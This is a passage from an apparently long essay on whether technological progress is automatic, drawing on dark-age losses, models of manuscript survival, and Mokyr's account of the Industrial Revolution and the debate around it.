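The best defence of automatic progress is that nobody wanted these technologies while they were lost. This is sometimes right. People in the medieval Middle East gave up wheeled carts for centuries, probably because camels were cheaper. Low demand may also explain much of the gap in concrete, since early medieval kings weren't building many harbours or giant domes. One could therefore measure recovery time from when demand returned. On that measure, Fogbank took about eight years from the decision to make it again, including the time to build a new plant. The Royal Navy's gap in preventing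 scurvy still counts in full, because sailors never stopped needing to avoid the disease.

Modern recoveries seem to be faster, at least when somebody with money wants the technology back. Chemists can now detect impurities that a wootz smith could not. But recovery can still be slow and incomplete. Polaroid stopped making instant film in 2008. The entrepreneurs who bought its last factory got the machines but not the formulas, and the specialist chemical suppliers had gone out of business. Krzyzanowski judges that after more than 15 years of work, their film still doesn't match the original's quality, speed or stability.

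## What was lost and what was kept in dark ages

The Royal Navy forgot how to prevent scurvy while its ships and guns went on improving. In a dark age, a whole society seems to go backwards at once. People who think progress depends on preserving ideas often treat dark ages as their best evidence, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. After some collapses, people made, built and traded far less than their ancestors had.
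2. They did less because they had lost the necessary knowledge.
3. Recovering it took centuries.
4. Progress is therefore not automatic.

The usual examples of dark ages are Greece after about 1200 BC and the western Roman Empire after the fifth century. Krzyzanowski gives a popular account of the Roman case, in which roads and aqueducts became mysteries to Europeans because nobody was left to copy the manuals or train new engineers. Archaeologists have good evidence that people in both places came to make and build much less. It is harder to establish whether they had forgotten how, because people also stop making things when nobody is buying them.

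### The end of Linear B

Around 1200 BC, fires destroyed most of the palaces of Mycenaean Greece. Scribes had kept accounts of the palaces' large flocks, stores and workforces in Linear B, a script with nearly ninety signs for syllables and many more for goods such as oil and sheep. No writing survives from the Greek mainland for roughly the next four centuries. Greeks there began to write again in the eighth century BC, using an alphabet they adapted from the Phoenicians, a trading people from what is now Lebanon. Nobody could read Linear B until 1952, when the architect Michael Ventris showed that it recorded an early form of Greek.

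Knowledge of Linear B was lost after the scribes who wrote it lost their jobs. Nearly everything that survives in the script is a list or a label, and nobody has found a letter, a law or a poem. Judging by the handwriting, about a hundred scribes wrote the surviving tablets at Knossos in Crete, and a few dozen wrote those at Pylos on the mainland. They all seem to have worked for palaces, so when the palaces fell, nobody else employed people to write the script. An elderly scribe could presumably still have taught it in 1170 BC, but by 1100 BC there was probably nobody alive who knew it.

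On Cyprus, people kept a related script, and Greek speakers there used a version of it until about the third century BC. The mainland Greeks got writing back from their neighbours and didn't have to reinvent it. Their new script had about two dozen letters, which made it easier to learn. By around 730 BC somebody had scratched verses on a drinking cup, which no one is known to have done in Linear B.

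Other skills improved during the gap. Greeks learned to make tools and weapons from iron. In the tenth century BC, people at Lefkandi, on the island of Euboea, put up a building nearly 50 metres long and buried a man and a woman beneath it with gold and goods from the Near East. Archaeologists found it only around 1980. The period is called "dark" partly because its people left no writing, which makes it easy to underestimate what else they could do.

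### Pots and roofs in Britain

Britain probably lost more than any other part of the western Roman empire. In the fourth century, ordinary households there used pottery that specialists made on a wheel and sold across whole regions, and many buildings had stone walls and tiled roofs. The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins, who thinks historians have played down the damage done by the fall of Rome, reports that the potter's wheel disappeared from Britain in the early fifth century and did not return for almost 300 years. Shipments of new coins largely stopped around 402, and people soon gave up using money for everyday purchases. Building in mortared stone almost stopped until missionaries began to put up churches around 600. Ward-Perkins concludes that the British economy became simpler than it had been before the Roman conquest of AD 43, when southern Britons already had wheel-made pots and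 their own coins.

Many historians prefer to describe these centuries as a transformation, and they are right that the evidence survives unevenly. Stone and tile last, while the timber halls that Anglo-Saxon carpenters built have rotted away. But uneven survival can't explain why the later pots are cruder and fewer, because fired clay lasts equally well from the Roman period and the centuries after it.

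The ship burial at Sutton Hoo in Suffolk, probably the grave of a king who died around 625, contained extraordinarily fine gold and garnet jewellery. It also held a wheel-thrown pottery bottle, apparently an import, which Ward-Perkins says would have been unremarkable in Roman times. A goldsmith can stay in business with one rich patron, while a potter with a wheel and a large kiln needs hundreds of customers of modest means, safe roads to reach them and preferably some small change. After 410 a British potter had none of these, which helps explain why the jeweller's skills survived better than the potter's.

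Ward-Perkins adds that Roman prosperity had made people vulnerable. When households could buy good pots from a specialist fifty miles away, few of their neighbours needed to know how to make them, so there was little local skill to fall back on when trade stopped. This is plausible, and it means that people can lose knowledge within a generation or two of losing a market.

While the west collapsed, people around the Aegean and in Syria went on making fine pottery, using coins and building in stone throughout the fifth century and much of the sixth.

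### Lead in Greenland ice

Ancient metalworkers got most of their silver by smelting lead ore, which sent lead into the air. Winds carried some of it to Greenland, where snow buried it in yearly layers. Earlier attempts to infer the state of the Roman economy from this lead relied on a few poorly dated samples. In *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars* (2018), McConnell, Wilson and colleagues measured the lead in the ice continuously, with more than one reading for each year, and estimated European emissions from 1100 BC to AD 800.

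Emissions rose as Phoenicians, Carthaginians and then Romans expanded mining, mainly in Spain, and they stayed at their highest level during the first two centuries of the Roman Empire. They fell sharply during the Antonine plague, which began in 165, and again during another plague in the third century, then remained low for more than 500 years.

These dates are a problem for the argument from dark ages. The fall started about three centuries before the last western emperor lost his throne in 476. In 200 the empire still had its schools, workshops and libraries, and its mints still struck silver coins. But it had fewer miners, and its government soon became much less stable. Such an early decline is poor evidence that people had forgotten how to smelt ore.

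Peat bogs also trap lead, and *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* reports an emissions index that fell by a third in the years 500 to 1000, from about 63 to about 42, its lowest level since the Copper Age. The index then climbed to about 91 in the High Middle Ages and about 130 in the later Middle Ages, roughly twice its level before the fall. The suggested causes of the fall include plague, a colder climate and the weakening of Roman institutions, none of which is a loss of metallurgical skill. Researchers still disagree about how much each cause mattered.

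Lead is an imperfect measure even of production. *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution* finds that records vary widely between regions, and raises the possibility that people in some periods recycled old metal instead of smelting ore, although recycling may pollute too. The late Roman world had plenty of scrap. Burja and Landau-Taylor (2023) point out in *Our Knowledge of History Decays Over Time* that emperors melted down bronze statues to pay their soldiers.

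### Mills and ploughs

Medieval Europeans also went beyond the Romans in some technologies. The Romans had watermills, but medieval Europeans built far more of them. In 619, monks at Nendrum in the north of Ireland built a mill powered by the tide, one of the earliest known anywhere. Domesday Book, the survey of England that William the Conqueror ordered in 1085, lists about 6,000 mills. By 1300 Europeans also had windmills, spectacles and mechanical clocks.

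The heavy plough probably mattered more than any of these. The Romans mostly used a light plough that scratched a groove in the ground, which worked well in the thin, dry soils of the Mediterranean. The heavy plough has a blade that cuts downwards, a share that cuts underneath and a curved board that turns the slice over. Farmers could use it to cultivate the wet clay of northern Europe, which is fertile but hard to work. The ridges it left also helped to drain the fields.

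In 1962 the historian Lynn White argued that the heavy plough had shifted Europe's centre of gravity north. The economists Thomas Andersen, Peter Jensen and Christian Skovsgaard tested this in 2016 by comparing regions with a lot of fertile clay to regions with little, before and after the plough came into wide use around the year 1000. The clay regions pulled ahead only afterwards, as they should have if White was right. The plough seems to account for a little over 10% of the growth in population density and towns during the High Middle Ages. Something else, such as rising demand for grain, may have favoured clay soils at the same time, but the comparison is much better evidence than the coincidence of dates White had to rely on.

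European cropland more than doubled between 800 and 1300, and the population around the Baltic may have grown from 4.6 million to 9.5 million, according to *Recovery from multi‐millennial natural coastal hypoxia in the Stockholm Archipelago, Baltic Sea*, a study of seabed sediments.

Historians now tend to avoid the term "dark age" for reasons like these. The term goes back to the fourteenth-century poet Petrarch, who admired ancient Latin literature and thought little of what came after it. The year 700 would seem very dark to a reader of Cicero, but it might not to a peasant with a better plough than his great-grandfather's. The objection is fair but can go too far, because evidence that medieval farming advanced doesn't rule out a decline in pottery.

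Henrich's model predicts this mixture of gains in easy skills and losses in hard ones. Most people in early medieval Europe farmed, so millions of people could invent or learn better farming methods. Only a few hundred specialists built heated floors and large domes, and they depended on rich cities.

### How the texts survived

Farmers could pass on the heavy plough without writing anything down. The survival of ancient science depended much more on books, because nobody could have passed on Ptolemy's astronomy without writing.

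The Library of Alexandria is the most famous example of books being lost, but it is probably a misleading one. Ancient writers disagreed about how big it was and how it ended. Ovenden (2024), in *The Social Importance of the Preservation of Knowledge*, says modern scholars reject the story of a single great fire. The library declined slowly through neglect and lack of money, and had vanished by the fourth century. Euclid is said to have written his *Elements* there, but the book survived the library's loss. One of the oldest complete copies, now in Oxford, comes from Constantinople and dates from 888.

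The decay of papyrus was a more general danger. In the damp climate of western Europe, according to Krzyzanowski, most papyrus scrolls needed recopying every century or so. If each text has a 90% chance of being copied each century, 59% of texts last five centuries. If the chance is 50%, only 3% do, even if nobody destroys any. Between the third and fifth centuries, the western elites who had paid for copies grew poorer and then largely disappeared. In the same period, readers who wanted a text to last had to have it copied onto parchment, which is far more durable. A work that nobody wanted during the change to parchment had little chance of surviving.

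Romans had translated little Greek science into Latin, and by the third century few western readers knew Greek. Much of what medieval scholars lacked was therefore knowledge that Latin speakers had never had.

Copyists in the West chose texts that they or their pupils needed. According to *Transmission and Survival of Iberian Patristic Texts (3rd–5th Centuries)* (Guidi, Moins and Camps, 2025), they widely copied liturgy and the major Church Fathers, and favoured ancient works that schools used to teach reading and rhetoric. They produced few books at first. *Comment on "How Science Survived"* (Declercq, 2005) puts the number of surviving manuscripts at about 500 from the years 500 to 750 and about 7,000 from 751 to 900, when Charlemagne and his successors promoted schools. Part of the difference arose later, when readers discarded old books whose script had become unfamiliar. Still, many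 Latin classics survive only through copies that monks made in the ninth century.

People in Constantinople could read the Greek originals and never stopped copying them. From the mid-eighth century, caliphs and wealthy patrons in Baghdad also paid for translations of Greek science into Arabic. The physician Hunayn ibn Ishaq, who translated much of Galen's medicine in the ninth century, wrote that he had searched for one of Galen's books in Mesopotamia, Syria, Palestine and Egypt, and found only about half of it, in Damascus. Some works survive only because of such efforts. Apollonius wrote eight books on the geometry of ellipses and other conic sections. Four survive in Greek, three more survive only in Arabic, and the last is lost.

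In the twelfth century, Gerard of Cremona went to Toledo in Spain to find Ptolemy's *Almagest*, learned Arabic, and translated about 70 works into Latin. Other translators worked directly from Greek. They brought back ancient science along with what Arabic-speaking scholars had added, including algebra and better optics. This work transmitted knowledge as well as texts, since nobody can translate a treatise on conic sections well without understanding it.

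### Copies made and copies destroyed

In 2005 the geologist John Cisne proposed treating the manuscripts of a text like a population of animals. Each copy has some chance per year of a scribe copying it, at rate λ, and some chance of destruction, at rate μ. Suppose a text starts with one copy, and call the chance that all its descendants eventually disappear *q*. The next thing to happen to that copy is either destruction, with probability μ/(λ + μ), or copying, with probability λ/(λ + μ). After copying there are two manuscripts, and the text disappears only if both lines fail, which has probability *q*². So

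*q* = (μ + λ*q*²) / (λ + μ)

If scribes copy faster than manuscripts perish, the answer is *q* = μ/λ. If they don't, extinction is certain. With *M* copies to begin with, the chance of extinction is (μ/λ)^*M*:

| Copies made for each one destroyed | Chance of extinction from 1 copy | From 3 copies | From 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 83% | 58% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
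| 15 | 7% | 0.03% | almost zero |

A text is most likely to be lost while only a few copies exist. Once there are ten, it is fairly safe as long as copying stays even slightly ahead of destruction. If copying falls behind permanently, having more copies only delays the loss of the text.

Cisne fitted the model to four technical works by Bede, the eighth-century English monk, including a standard textbook on calculating the calendar. He estimated that scribes had copied each manuscript 15 to 30 times as fast as manuscripts perished, and that a manuscript had a half-life of four to nine centuries. As a check, he looked at 35 works that Bede listed as his own. If each work had a 7% chance of extinction, two or three should be missing, and three are. Cisne inferred that many, and perhaps most, of the technical works that circulated in Latin on parchment in the early Middle Ages have survived.

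Declercq thinks Cisne badly underestimated the losses. Cisne's figures imply that fewer than 300 copies of Bede's textbook existed in the ninth century. But Charlemagne's empire had about 880 cathedral and monastery libraries, the book was central to the curriculum, and many libraries owned several copies. Declercq also finds constant rates of copying and destruction implausible for manuscripts, since wars, fashions and changes of script affected both.

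He is probably right about the number of manuscripts, but this weakens Cisne's claim about texts less than it seems to. If a thousand copies of Bede's textbook once existed, the textbook itself was safer than Cisne thought. The more serious problem is that Bede was unusually popular. Only one of Pliny the Elder's seven works survives, and very few of the roughly 2,000 works he drew on for it. Cisne suspected that most of the lost works disappeared in the change from papyrus to parchment, before the period his model covers.

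The model also assumes that manuscripts perish independently, which is as doubtful as the same assumption about workshops. More than 6,000 medieval books from some 500 British libraries are still identifiable, but Declercq notes that nearly half come from only 14 of those libraries. When Henry VIII closed the monasteries in the 1530s, nearly all their libraries suffered at about the same time, so ten copies of a text in ten English abbeys were much less safe than ten copies in ten countries. Glastonbury Abbey had at least 1,500 to 2,000 books, and Ovenden says about sixty survive. Grocers, soap sellers and bookbinders bought many monastic books as scrap.

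### Estimating the missing works

Historians can't count works that left no trace, but they can estimate how many there were. Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. They treated each medieval tale of knights and heroes as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. If many works survive in exactly one copy and few in two, a lot of others probably survive in none. The basic estimate is

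missing works ≈ (works with one copy)² / (2 × works with two copies)

Across six languages, 326 works survive in one manuscript and 143 in two, which gives about 370 missing works. Adding the 799 known ones makes about 1,170, so about 68% survive. The arithmetic is the same as for the possible inventions that nobody made. An extension of the method estimates how many manuscripts there once were:

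| Language | Known works | Estimated share of works surviving | Estimated share of manuscripts surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69 | 38.6% | 4.9% |
| Dutch | 75 | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| French | 222 | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 77.3% | 16.9% |
| German | 128 | 79.0% | 14.5% |
| Irish | 188 | 81.0% | 19.2% |
| All six | 799 | 68.3% | 9.0% |

These figures are upper limits on survival, because the method tends to miss the rarest works. But even if more than nine in ten manuscripts have been lost, most works probably survive.

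The good results for Iceland and Ireland are surprising, given how badly small island populations did at preserving tools. Kestemont and colleagues attribute them partly to scribes there spreading their copying more evenly over the available works, while French readers wanted many copies of a few favourites. Suppose two literatures each have 100 works and 1,000 manuscripts, and each manuscript has a 10% chance of surviving. If every work in the first has ten copies, about 65 works survive. If ten works in the second have 91 copies each and the other ninety have one, about 19 survive. Irish and Icelandic scribes also kept copying by hand long after printing had arrived elsewhere, which may have helped.

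Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025) give a more pessimistic estimate in *On the Transmission of Texts*. They simulated thousands of texts with a model like Cisne's and looked for the rates of copying and loss that best matched surviving French tales. In their simulations, scribes copied manuscripts for 250 years, and for another 250 years manuscripts could only perish. In the best match, a manuscript was copied about twice in its lifetime, and manuscripts had a half-life of 40 to 60 years. Only 40–50% of works and around 1% of manuscripts survived. The version published in July 2026 puts the loss of manuscripts at over 95%, according to Popular Science's *60% of medieval knight tales lost to time*.

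Most texts that died out did so early, with a half-life of about 30 years. The Debrief's *Scholars Uncover Evidence of 'Lost' Medieval Manuscripts Using Simulations* therefore emphasises how many copies scribes made in a text's first years.

Camps and colleagues found that real literatures had more runaway successes than their simulations produced. *Why Do Older Books Survive (Sometimes)?*, a follow-up by Godreau, Moins and colleagues, shows that constant rates also leave too few old books. They calculate that a manuscript from 1450 should be 15 times as likely to survive as one from 1300. But so many survive from around 1300 that scribes would have had to copy most manuscripts several times a year. They suggest that people read and copied cheap books until they fell apart, while collectors kept expensive ones on shelves. Their test of this is preliminary, since they don't yet know which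 surviving manuscripts belong to which kind. If they are right, a library can give a poor idea of what people were learning from, because the working copies wore out.

It isn't clear how to apply these figures to technology. Romances had more readers than treatises on gears, so a smaller share of technical works may have survived. But a technique, unlike a romance, can outlast its manual if people keep using it or a later book describes it. Euclid's *Elements* displaced earlier geometry textbooks but preserved much of their content.

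Burja and Landau-Taylor miss some of this difference when they argue that knowledge decays over time. They cite an estimate that even fragments survive from only 13% of the roughly 2,000 ancient Greek authors we know by name, and conclude that losses must outpace rediscoveries in the long run. That conclusion is reasonable for history but less so for science, because people can repeat an experiment but not a conversation from 300 BC. They also acknowledge that later works in mathematics and the hard sciences mostly absorb the important parts of earlier ones.

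### Lost markets and lost ideas

When a craft disappears, one way to tell whether people lost the knowledge or only the demand is to see what they do when demand returns. In 674 the English abbot Benedict Biscop founded a monastery at Monkwearmouth and wanted a stone church with glass windows. Bede, who grew up there, writes that Biscop brought masons from Gaul and then sent for glassmakers, because nobody in Britain knew the craft. The glassmakers finished the windows and taught the English how to make glass.

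The Britons had lost the knowledge of how to build stone churches with glass windows, but that explains little of the long gap in building them. Once a rich man wanted one, he could get the skills from across the Channel fairly quickly. For most of the time since 410, hardly anyone in Britain had been able to pay for one. The same is probably true of Greek writing, though we don't know exactly when demand for it revived.

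Some techniques fall out of use because their market disappears. Such losses count against the view that progress is automatic, since a plague or the fall of a government can evidently set a region back by centuries. But if the knowledge survives and people just have no use for it, the loss gives little support to the view that progress depends on preserving ideas. Dark ages show that technology can decline, though people who cite them usually overstate how much of the decline came from forgetting.

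The losses were also local. While western Europeans were giving up coins and tiled roofs, people in Constantinople, Baghdad, India and China were doing mathematics, building in stone and running large cities. Western Europeans could recover from a loss by learning from these places, as the Polar Inuit learned from migrants. Dark ages are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if everyone lost an idea at once.

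Archimedes' *Method* came closer to being lost everywhere. In it, he explained how he found areas and volumes by imagining shapes cut into thin slices and weighing the slices against one another, which anticipates part of calculus. The only known copy is a tenth-century Byzantine manuscript. In the thirteenth century somebody scraped off the text and wrote prayers over it, and no modern scholar read the *Method* until 1906.

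Other people found the idea anyway. Around the year 500, Zu Gengzhi in China worked out the volume of a sphere by comparing slices, apparently without knowing anything of Archimedes. In 1635 the Italian mathematician Bonaventura Cavalieri published a general method of the same kind. He had never seen the *Method* either, although he knew some of Archimedes' other surviving works. This is good evidence that important ideas recur even without a shared literature, but the first rediscovery took roughly 700 years and the second another 1,100.

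## The Enlightenment and the Industrial Revolution

Cavalieri published his method in 1635, and within about fifty years Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz had independently turned ideas like his into calculus. Technology sped up somewhat later. According to *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a popular account of that year's Nobel prize in economics edited by Kerstin Enflo and John Hassler, income per person in Britain and Sweden hardly grew between 1300 and 1700, even though Europeans had windmills, heavy ploughs and eventually printing presses. Over the past 200 years it has grown by around 1.5% a year in both countries, doubling about every 47 years.

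In its stronger form, the dependence view credits this change to better preservation. The best-known theory of this kind comes from the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who won half of the 2025 prize, though preservation is only part of it. He has developed the theory in several books, from *The Lever of Riches* (1990) to *A Culture of Growth* (2016), and it has five steps:

1. Before about 1750, people knew that many techniques worked but rarely knew why, so each burst of invention faded.
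2. From the seventeenth century, people who studied nature and people who made things increasingly learned from one another.
3. Print, letters and learned societies made it cheap to find out what others knew.
4. Britain had enough skilled artisans to turn designs into working machines.
5. British institutions gave people who stood to lose from new machines less power to stop them.

### Knowing how and knowing why

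Mokyr (2003), in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions for making or doing something, such as a recipe or an engineering drawing. Propositional knowledge describes how nature works. Discovering something that already exists, such as Neptune, adds to propositional knowledge, while inventing something new, such as Rudolf Diesel's engine, adds to prescriptive knowledge. Patent law makes the same distinction, covering inventions but not discoveries.

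Every technique relies on some propositional knowledge, which Mokyr calls its epistemic base, and the base can be very narrow. The Royal Navy knew little more about lemon juice than that it prevented scurvy, which was enough to use the technique but not to adapt it. People with a narrow base also waste effort on impossible projects, such as perpetual motion machines, because they can't tell in advance what will fail. A narrow base makes it harder to persuade others too. In the 1840s the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died in childbirth when doctors washed their hands, but he couldn't show that washing killed bacteria, and many doctors ignored him.

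Mokyr describes the period before 1750 as "a world of engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy". Trade, peace and better institutions could still raise incomes for centuries, and he thinks they explain most of the wealth of imperial Rome and medieval Italy. But growth must have been much slower than it is now. British income per person was about $4,100 in 1890, in 1990 dollars, and then grew by 1.4% a year. If it had grown at that rate for the previous 300 years, the average person in 1590 would have lived on about $61 a year.

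He also rejects the view that technological progress is automatic. He writes that many economists assume people are naturally innovative and technology is almost bound to advance in the right circumstances, but he finds this hard to reconcile with the historical record.

A weakness of the theory is that Mokyr counts the bare fact that a technique works as propositional knowledge. Every technique therefore has an epistemic base by definition, so the theory has to explain differences in progress by how wide the base is, and nobody has a way to measure width. If a historian judges a base to be narrow because improvement stopped, the explanation is circular. The scurvy case avoids this problem because we know independently what naval doctors believed about the disease, but establishing the general claim would take many such cases.

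### Print, letters and an encyclopaedia

Mokyr counts something as known to a society if any of its members knows it. A secret kept by one monk would qualify, so he pays close attention to access costs, meaning how difficult or expensive it is for someone else to acquire a piece of knowledge. If access costs are high enough, he says, the knowledge has in effect disappeared. They don't have to be low for everyone. Few people can use Schrödinger's wave equation, but anybody who needs it can find a physicist.

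Johannes Gutenberg's printing press, from about 1450, caused one of the largest drops in history in the cost of obtaining knowledge. By 1500, books cost about two-thirds less. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar found in 2011 that cities with a press by 1500 grew about 60% faster over the following century than similar cities without one, although they hadn't grown faster before. Printing also made texts much less likely to be lost, because a printer might produce several hundred copies in one run.

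Incomes in Europe did not begin their sustained rise until about three centuries after the printing press arrived, which suggests that preserving texts was not enough to cause it. Even Elizabeth Eisenstein, the historian who did most to establish the importance of printing, conceded that the effect of early technical books on science and technology was open to question.

Mokyr argues that how scholars used print mattered as much as print itself. By the seventeenth century they had an international network of correspondence, in which a scholar's reputation depended on publishing discoveries rather than hiding them. The Royal Society began meeting in London in 1660, and its journal followed in 1665. Europe's political divisions helped, since a thinker who offended one ruler could move to another country or have his books printed there. In the eighteenth century, manufacturers and natural philosophers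 met at provincial clubs such as the Lunar Society, to which James Watt and Matthew Boulton belonged.

The *Encyclopédie*, which Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert began publishing in Paris in 1751, combined theoretical and practical knowledge. It had articles on philosophy and mathematics, but Diderot also wanted to describe the crafts, and its eleven volumes of plates include detailed pictures of workshops and tools.

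*Human Capital and Industrialization* (Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2015) used subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie* to measure how many people in each French city followed science and technology. The authors' slides report a list of more than 7,000 subscriptions in 193 cities. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster once France had begun to industrialise, but not before. If the subscribers had gathered in cities that were already growing, the link should have appeared earlier too. Soldiers' heights, disposable income and industrial activity showed the same pattern.

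More literate places in France were more developed at any one time, but they didn't grow faster. Squicciarini and Voigtländer combined British patent records with a French survey of firms from the 1840s, and found that cities with more subscribers to the Encyclopédie had more productive firms in industries whose technology was advancing. Preserved texts therefore seem to have contributed most to growth where some people were equipped to use them.

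The pattern is what Mokyr would expect, but other explanations are possible, and the study can't show that anyone learned anything from the *Encyclopédie*. VoxEU's *Knowledge elites enlightenment and industrialisation* reports that many subscribers were noblemen with an interest in science, who probably also had money and useful friends. Those advantages might have become more valuable after 1750 for reasons unrelated to books.

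### Why Britain and not France

France had the *Encyclopédie* and better engineering theory than Britain. But Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda argue in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023) that Britain was ahead in its supply of artisans who could build complicated machines.

An earlier version, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), gives many examples. Thomas Newcomen couldn't make the valves for his steam engine properly until metalworkers near Birmingham helped him in about 1712. James Watt built an experimental engine in Scotland in 1768, but its flimsy cylinder fitted badly, and he made little progress until he moved to Birmingham in 1774. Cotton spinners advertised for clockmakers because the gears in their machines were much like those in a clock. Insurance contracts listed a mill's machinery as its "clockmaker's work".

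French inventors sometimes built new machine tools before their British and American counterparts. Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a sliding tool holder around 1750, about forty years before David Wilkinson in America and Henry Maudslay in England. A Frenchman called Senot, about whom almost nothing else is known, made a screw-cutting lathe a few years before Maudslay did in 1797. Both machines could count as examples of multiple discovery, but nobody in France developed either of them, while Maudslay's successors built a machine-tool industry.

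Steel shows how much of this skill was tacit. In 1740, in Sheffield, the clockmaker Benjamin Huntsman found a way to make high-quality steel in crucibles. His local competitors soon copied it, but the French could not make such steel consistently, despite repeated, expensive efforts by their government. Furnace workers had to keep a high, even heat for days with coal that varied from seam to seam, and they learned to do this from other furnace workers.

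To test the theory, Kelly and colleagues compared the 41 counties of England. No eighteenth-century census recorded occupations, so they estimated each county's mechanical skill by counting the mechanics and toolmakers over 60 in the 1851 census who had been born there. Most of these men would have started their apprenticeships in the 1790s. In the 2020 version of the paper, mechanical skill, low wages in the 1760s and access to markets together accounted for about 70% of the variation in how many men worked in textiles in 1831. The estimates imply that, all else equal, a county with 10% more skilled men had about 21% more of its men in textiles, and a county with 10% higher wages had about 44% fewer. Literacy, banks, water power and distance from coal added very little to the explanation.

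Gloucestershire dominated the English wool industry in the mid-eighteenth century, but it had few mechanics and failed to mechanise, and the industry moved to West Yorkshire.

Cotton mills might have produced skilled mechanics rather than depended on them. To guard against this, Kelly and colleagues estimated skill from the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780, which should have been low where many skilled masters were competing for apprentices. Skill estimated this way still predicted textile employment, though with a much larger margin of error. It did not predict employment in shoemaking or woodworking, where technology had hardly changed. This is reassuring because a measure that only identified economically lively counties would probably have predicted employment in those trades too.

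*The Last Crusade*, an essay on the published study, doubts that the fees solve the problem, because the number of masters in a county in 1770 could itself depend on trade or an early textile industry. The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson, for instance, think that Atlantic commerce, including slavery and cotton, created the demand for artisans. The essay also points out that a comparison of English counties can't show that skill was what distinguished England from France.

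The data are also hard to interpret because the census recorded men's occupations in 1851, and a blacksmith's apprentice from Lancashire might have become a mechanic because there were cotton mills nearby. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that many of the men had changed trades this way. They also found that the number of watchmakers, gunsmiths and locksmiths, who had the older skills, predicted very little. They take this as a sign of how adaptable the artisans were. That may be right, but the same result would be expected if the industry had produced the mechanics. The comparison is therefore good evidence that skill and industry grew together, but weaker evidence that skill came first.

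If the theory is broadly right, much of what Britain needed to preserve was the skill of its craftsmen rather than knowledge in books. *The Wheels of Change* (2022), a study of the craftsmen called wrights, traces their skills back to the medieval economy and concludes that technical competence mattered much more than schooling in the early stages of industrialisation. Masters passed on these skills by training apprentices. English guilds were weak by the late seventeenth century, so growing trades could take on more apprentices quickly.

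### Inventors who knew little science

The emphasis on artisans creates a problem for Mokyr's second step. If Britain led because of its mechanics, and the best theorists were French, it isn't obvious that propositional knowledge had much to do with the Industrial Revolution. James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny in the 1760s, was a tinkerer, and Econlib notes that his machine didn't depend on any broader scientific principle. Any competent carpenter could build one. Samuel Crompton, who spent at least six years developing the spinning mule, had taught himself all the mechanics he knew. Kelly and colleagues say that formal engineering science didn't show its full practical value until after the mid-nineteenth century.

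One reply is that science gave inventors an experimental method as well as theories. The engineer John Smeaton borrowed this method from natural philosophers. In the 1750s he built a model water wheel and changed one feature at a time, measuring how much work it did. He had no adequate theory of moving water, but his experiments showed that a wheel gets more work from water falling into buckets at the top than from a stream pushing paddles at the bottom.

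Instruments also linked science to industry. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2022), in *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions*, look for the connection in the practical mathematics used by navigators, surveyors and instrument makers. Robert Hooke or Christiaan Huygens devised the balance spring while trying to make a clock that would keep time at sea. The spring made practical watches possible, and the large watch industry that followed trained people whom the cotton mills later hired, so a mechanic could benefit from this work without having read Newton.

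Some inventions did depend on discoveries about nature. Newcomen's engine condensed steam to leave a partial vacuum in a cylinder, and air pressure pushed the piston down. He probably could not have planned such a machine before seventeenth-century experiments showed that air has weight and presses on an emptied vessel. Henry Cort, who patented a better way of making wrought iron in the 1780s, had little education but consulted the chemist Joseph Black.

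Mokyr's best reply is that propositional knowledge kept growth going after the first inventions. Earlier clusters of inventions in Europe had ended without lasting growth, and those of the 1760s and 1770s might have done the same. Instead, growth continued, and from the middle of the nineteenth century the new industries depended more and more on science. Sadi Carnot's attempt in 1824 to work out how much power a steam engine could get from its heat led to thermodynamics, and in the 1890s Diesel used thermodynamic theory to design his engine. Studying an existing technique had produced knowledge of nature that led to a better technique. But with this reply, the theory explains why growth continued after about 1820 and leaves the start of the Industrial Revolution largely to the artisans.

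### Belief in progress and the power to stop it

Mokyr also thinks that educated Europeans came to believe they could improve the world by gathering useful knowledge. Beliefs are hard to measure, so *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress* (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2026) analyses the language of 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. It measures how much each work uses the language of science, religion, political economy and industry, and how much it uses the language of progress.

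The languages of science and religion began to separate in the mid-eighteenth century. Works that combined science with political economy became more progress-oriented during the Enlightenment. Works that used industrial language also became more progress-oriented from the eighteenth century onwards, especially if they dealt with science and political economy too. Optimism therefore seems to have grown most in practical writing, which fits Mokyr's view that manufacturers took part in the Enlightenment.

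The dates are less certain than one would expect from such a large sample. In a version with 173,031 works, Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2023) put both the separation of science from religion and the optimism of industrial works in the seventeenth century. If the dates moved by several decades or more as the study developed, it is weak evidence on whether optimism came before industry. Writers may also have become optimistic because they saw progress around them.

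The economist Carl Benedikt Frey emphasizes power more than belief. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), he argues that rulers, fearing unrest, had long sided with workers against machines that replaced them. British governments changed sides, making it a capital offence in 1769 to destroy a mill and later sending about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, textile workers who smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816. Mokyr makes a milder argument that Parliament gave rival interests a place to bargain, which made it harder for privileged groups to block change.

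Frey's *How Progress Ends* (2025) asks why technological leaders such as Song China, the Dutch Republic and Victorian Britain lost their lead. He argues that decentralised societies are better at exploring new ideas, because an inventor rejected by one patron can try another, while bureaucracies are better at spreading techniques that already work. A country that is good at one often fails to switch when it needs the other. The theory is plausible, but it is easy to fit to any history, because a boom can be credited to either decentralisation or bureaucracy, whichever the country had. It matters to the dependence view mainly because it describes how progress can stop in a society that has lost none of its knowledge.

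### High wages and cheap coal

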